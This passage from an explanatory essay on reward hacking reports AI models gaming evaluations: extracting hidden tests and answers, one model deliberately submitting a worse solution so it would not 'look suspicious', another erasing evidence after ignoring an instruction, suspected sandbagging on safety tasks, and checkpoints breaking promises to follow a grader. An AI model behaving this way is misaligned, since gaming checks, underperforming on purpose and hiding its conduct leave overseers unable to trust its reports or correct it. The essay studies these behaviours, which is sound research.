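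| GPT-5.6 Sol | Used draft submissions to extract information about hidden tests | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Obtained the correct labels without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution | No, but it disguised how it got its result |

o3 apparently understood that some of these solutions were unwanted. METR asked it ten times whether the plan to find the scorer's answer fitted the user's intention, and it said no every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

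METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the main result almost meaningless. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model, as quoted by R&D World.

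METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. It would worry more about a future model that showed fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. Some models have already concealed misbehavior. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes another METR study in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. This resembles input tampering, because anyone judging the work would have relied on a false record.

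*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Anthropic's April 2026 system card in which Claude Mythos Preview submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the same card, gives hacking rates for coding problems that had no honest solution. Mythos Preview hacked in 37.5 per cent of attempts, or 20 per cent when its instructions discouraged hacking. The rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45 and 37.5 per cent respectively. Because cheating was the only way to pass these problems, the rates on ordinary work are probably much lower.

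More recent results look better but are hard to interpret. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by planting an illegitimate shortcut in the code around some very hard problems, and the model used it 0.0 per cent of the time, according to Transformer. The shortcut relied on a leak and did not involve changing the grader. Days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer also quotes an OpenAI employee working on monitoring who worried that the model was deliberately doing badly at safety tasks it disliked.

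### Weak graders in training

Developers find many of the same weaknesses in the environments they use to train models. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during a single training run. Some environments included the names of hidden tests in their feedback. Others left the correct repair in a project's version history, or a reference solution on the same machine. A model that uses any of these can be rewarded for finding the answer instead of working it out, without changing the grader.

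*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a search for leaks before training. A "hack agent" looks for exploits in each environment, the developers close the ones it finds, and the agent searches again until it finds no more. This can only rule out exploits within that agent's ability, so the developers also kept auditing throughout training. *Avalon-M1* describes its own audits before training in similar terms, and calls the training run "the real test" because increasingly capable agents were by then trying to maximise reward.

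Fixing the environment also avoids a risk of punishing the model. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise every hack a monitor detects, they also reward hacks the monitor misses. The REALab agent that learned to evade a tampering detector in 2020 is a small example of this.

### Is reward what the model is after?

A model that tampers with its reward may not have reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training with reward won't usually produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward over doing its task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat a pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

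In the four-part design of a learning agent, the critic's feedback goes to the learning element, so the performance element need not receive the feedback or represent the critic at all. Policy-gradient methods, to which Turner later limited the argument, work in this way. In their simplest form, the change after each attempt is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

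Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that determines the model's behaviour, $s$ is a programming task, $a$ is the program the model writes, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ scales each change to $\theta$. The reward affects how much $\theta$ changes, but the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes only the task as its input. The argument doesn't apply to agents like AIXI, which predict their reward and plan to maximise it.

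Very different habits can also earn the same reward. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, of which 990 have sound tests and ten have faulty ones. A model that always writes correct programs passes 990 times. A model that works out what the grader will accept passes all 1,000, and so does one that writes correct programs but has learned a separate trick for each of the ten faulty tests. Training will favour either of the other two over the first model, but they can't be told apart by their rewards alone. Only the model that works out what the grader will accept needs any idea of a grader.

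Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI expect training to favour the general strategy of tracking the grader, because it earns reward in almost every environment, while a trick may work in only one. Pretraining also exposes language models to text about rewards and graders, so they can already have thoughts about a grader when reinforcement learning starts, and training can reinforce those thoughts if they lead to reward. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than it seemed in 2022, but maintains that the hacking seen so far is almost all gaming. That description doesn't fit the cases in which o3 replaced the scoring function.

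Much of the experimental evidence fits Turner's account. The model in Denison's study could edit its reward in every trial but did so in only about one in 730, which is not how a reward optimizer would behave. Neither the models that copied hacks from other agents nor o3 in METR's tests received any reward for hacking, so they were following habits or examples. In Wu and Tang's small models, hacking correlated strongly with the shortcut direction and only weakly with a similar direction for awareness of being evaluated. The results with inoculation prompts also fit this account, because the same hacks can earn the same reward yet lead to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on the prompt.

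The most direct way to find out whether a grader matters to a model is to change what the model believes about the grader. None of these experiments did that, but Højmark and colleagues did, by training two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They put these beliefs in training documents rather than in the instructions because models often recognise a direct question about graders and users as a test.

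Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The models were checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
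|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader much more closely, even against what it believed the leadership wanted. The pattern was similar in a task about falsifying reports. As training went on, the checkpoints also sided with the grader more on neutral questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, but their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

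Learning to tamper had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to get reward by editing the test files used to grade them. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to tamper. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned test files, so these models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

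These results are hard to explain if the performance element has no representation of the critic. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to hack from harder ones. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

The study has limits, several of which its authors point out. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. The result also falls short of demonstrating Turner's reward optimizer. The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task, so finishing the task and getting reward never conflicted.

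The experiment also does not show why a model follows its grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in 2026, note that it may be hard to tell which motive a model has from its reasoning about oversight. Both kinds of model will try to satisfy a grader while it is evaluating them, but a model that seeks approval for another purpose has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that purpose.
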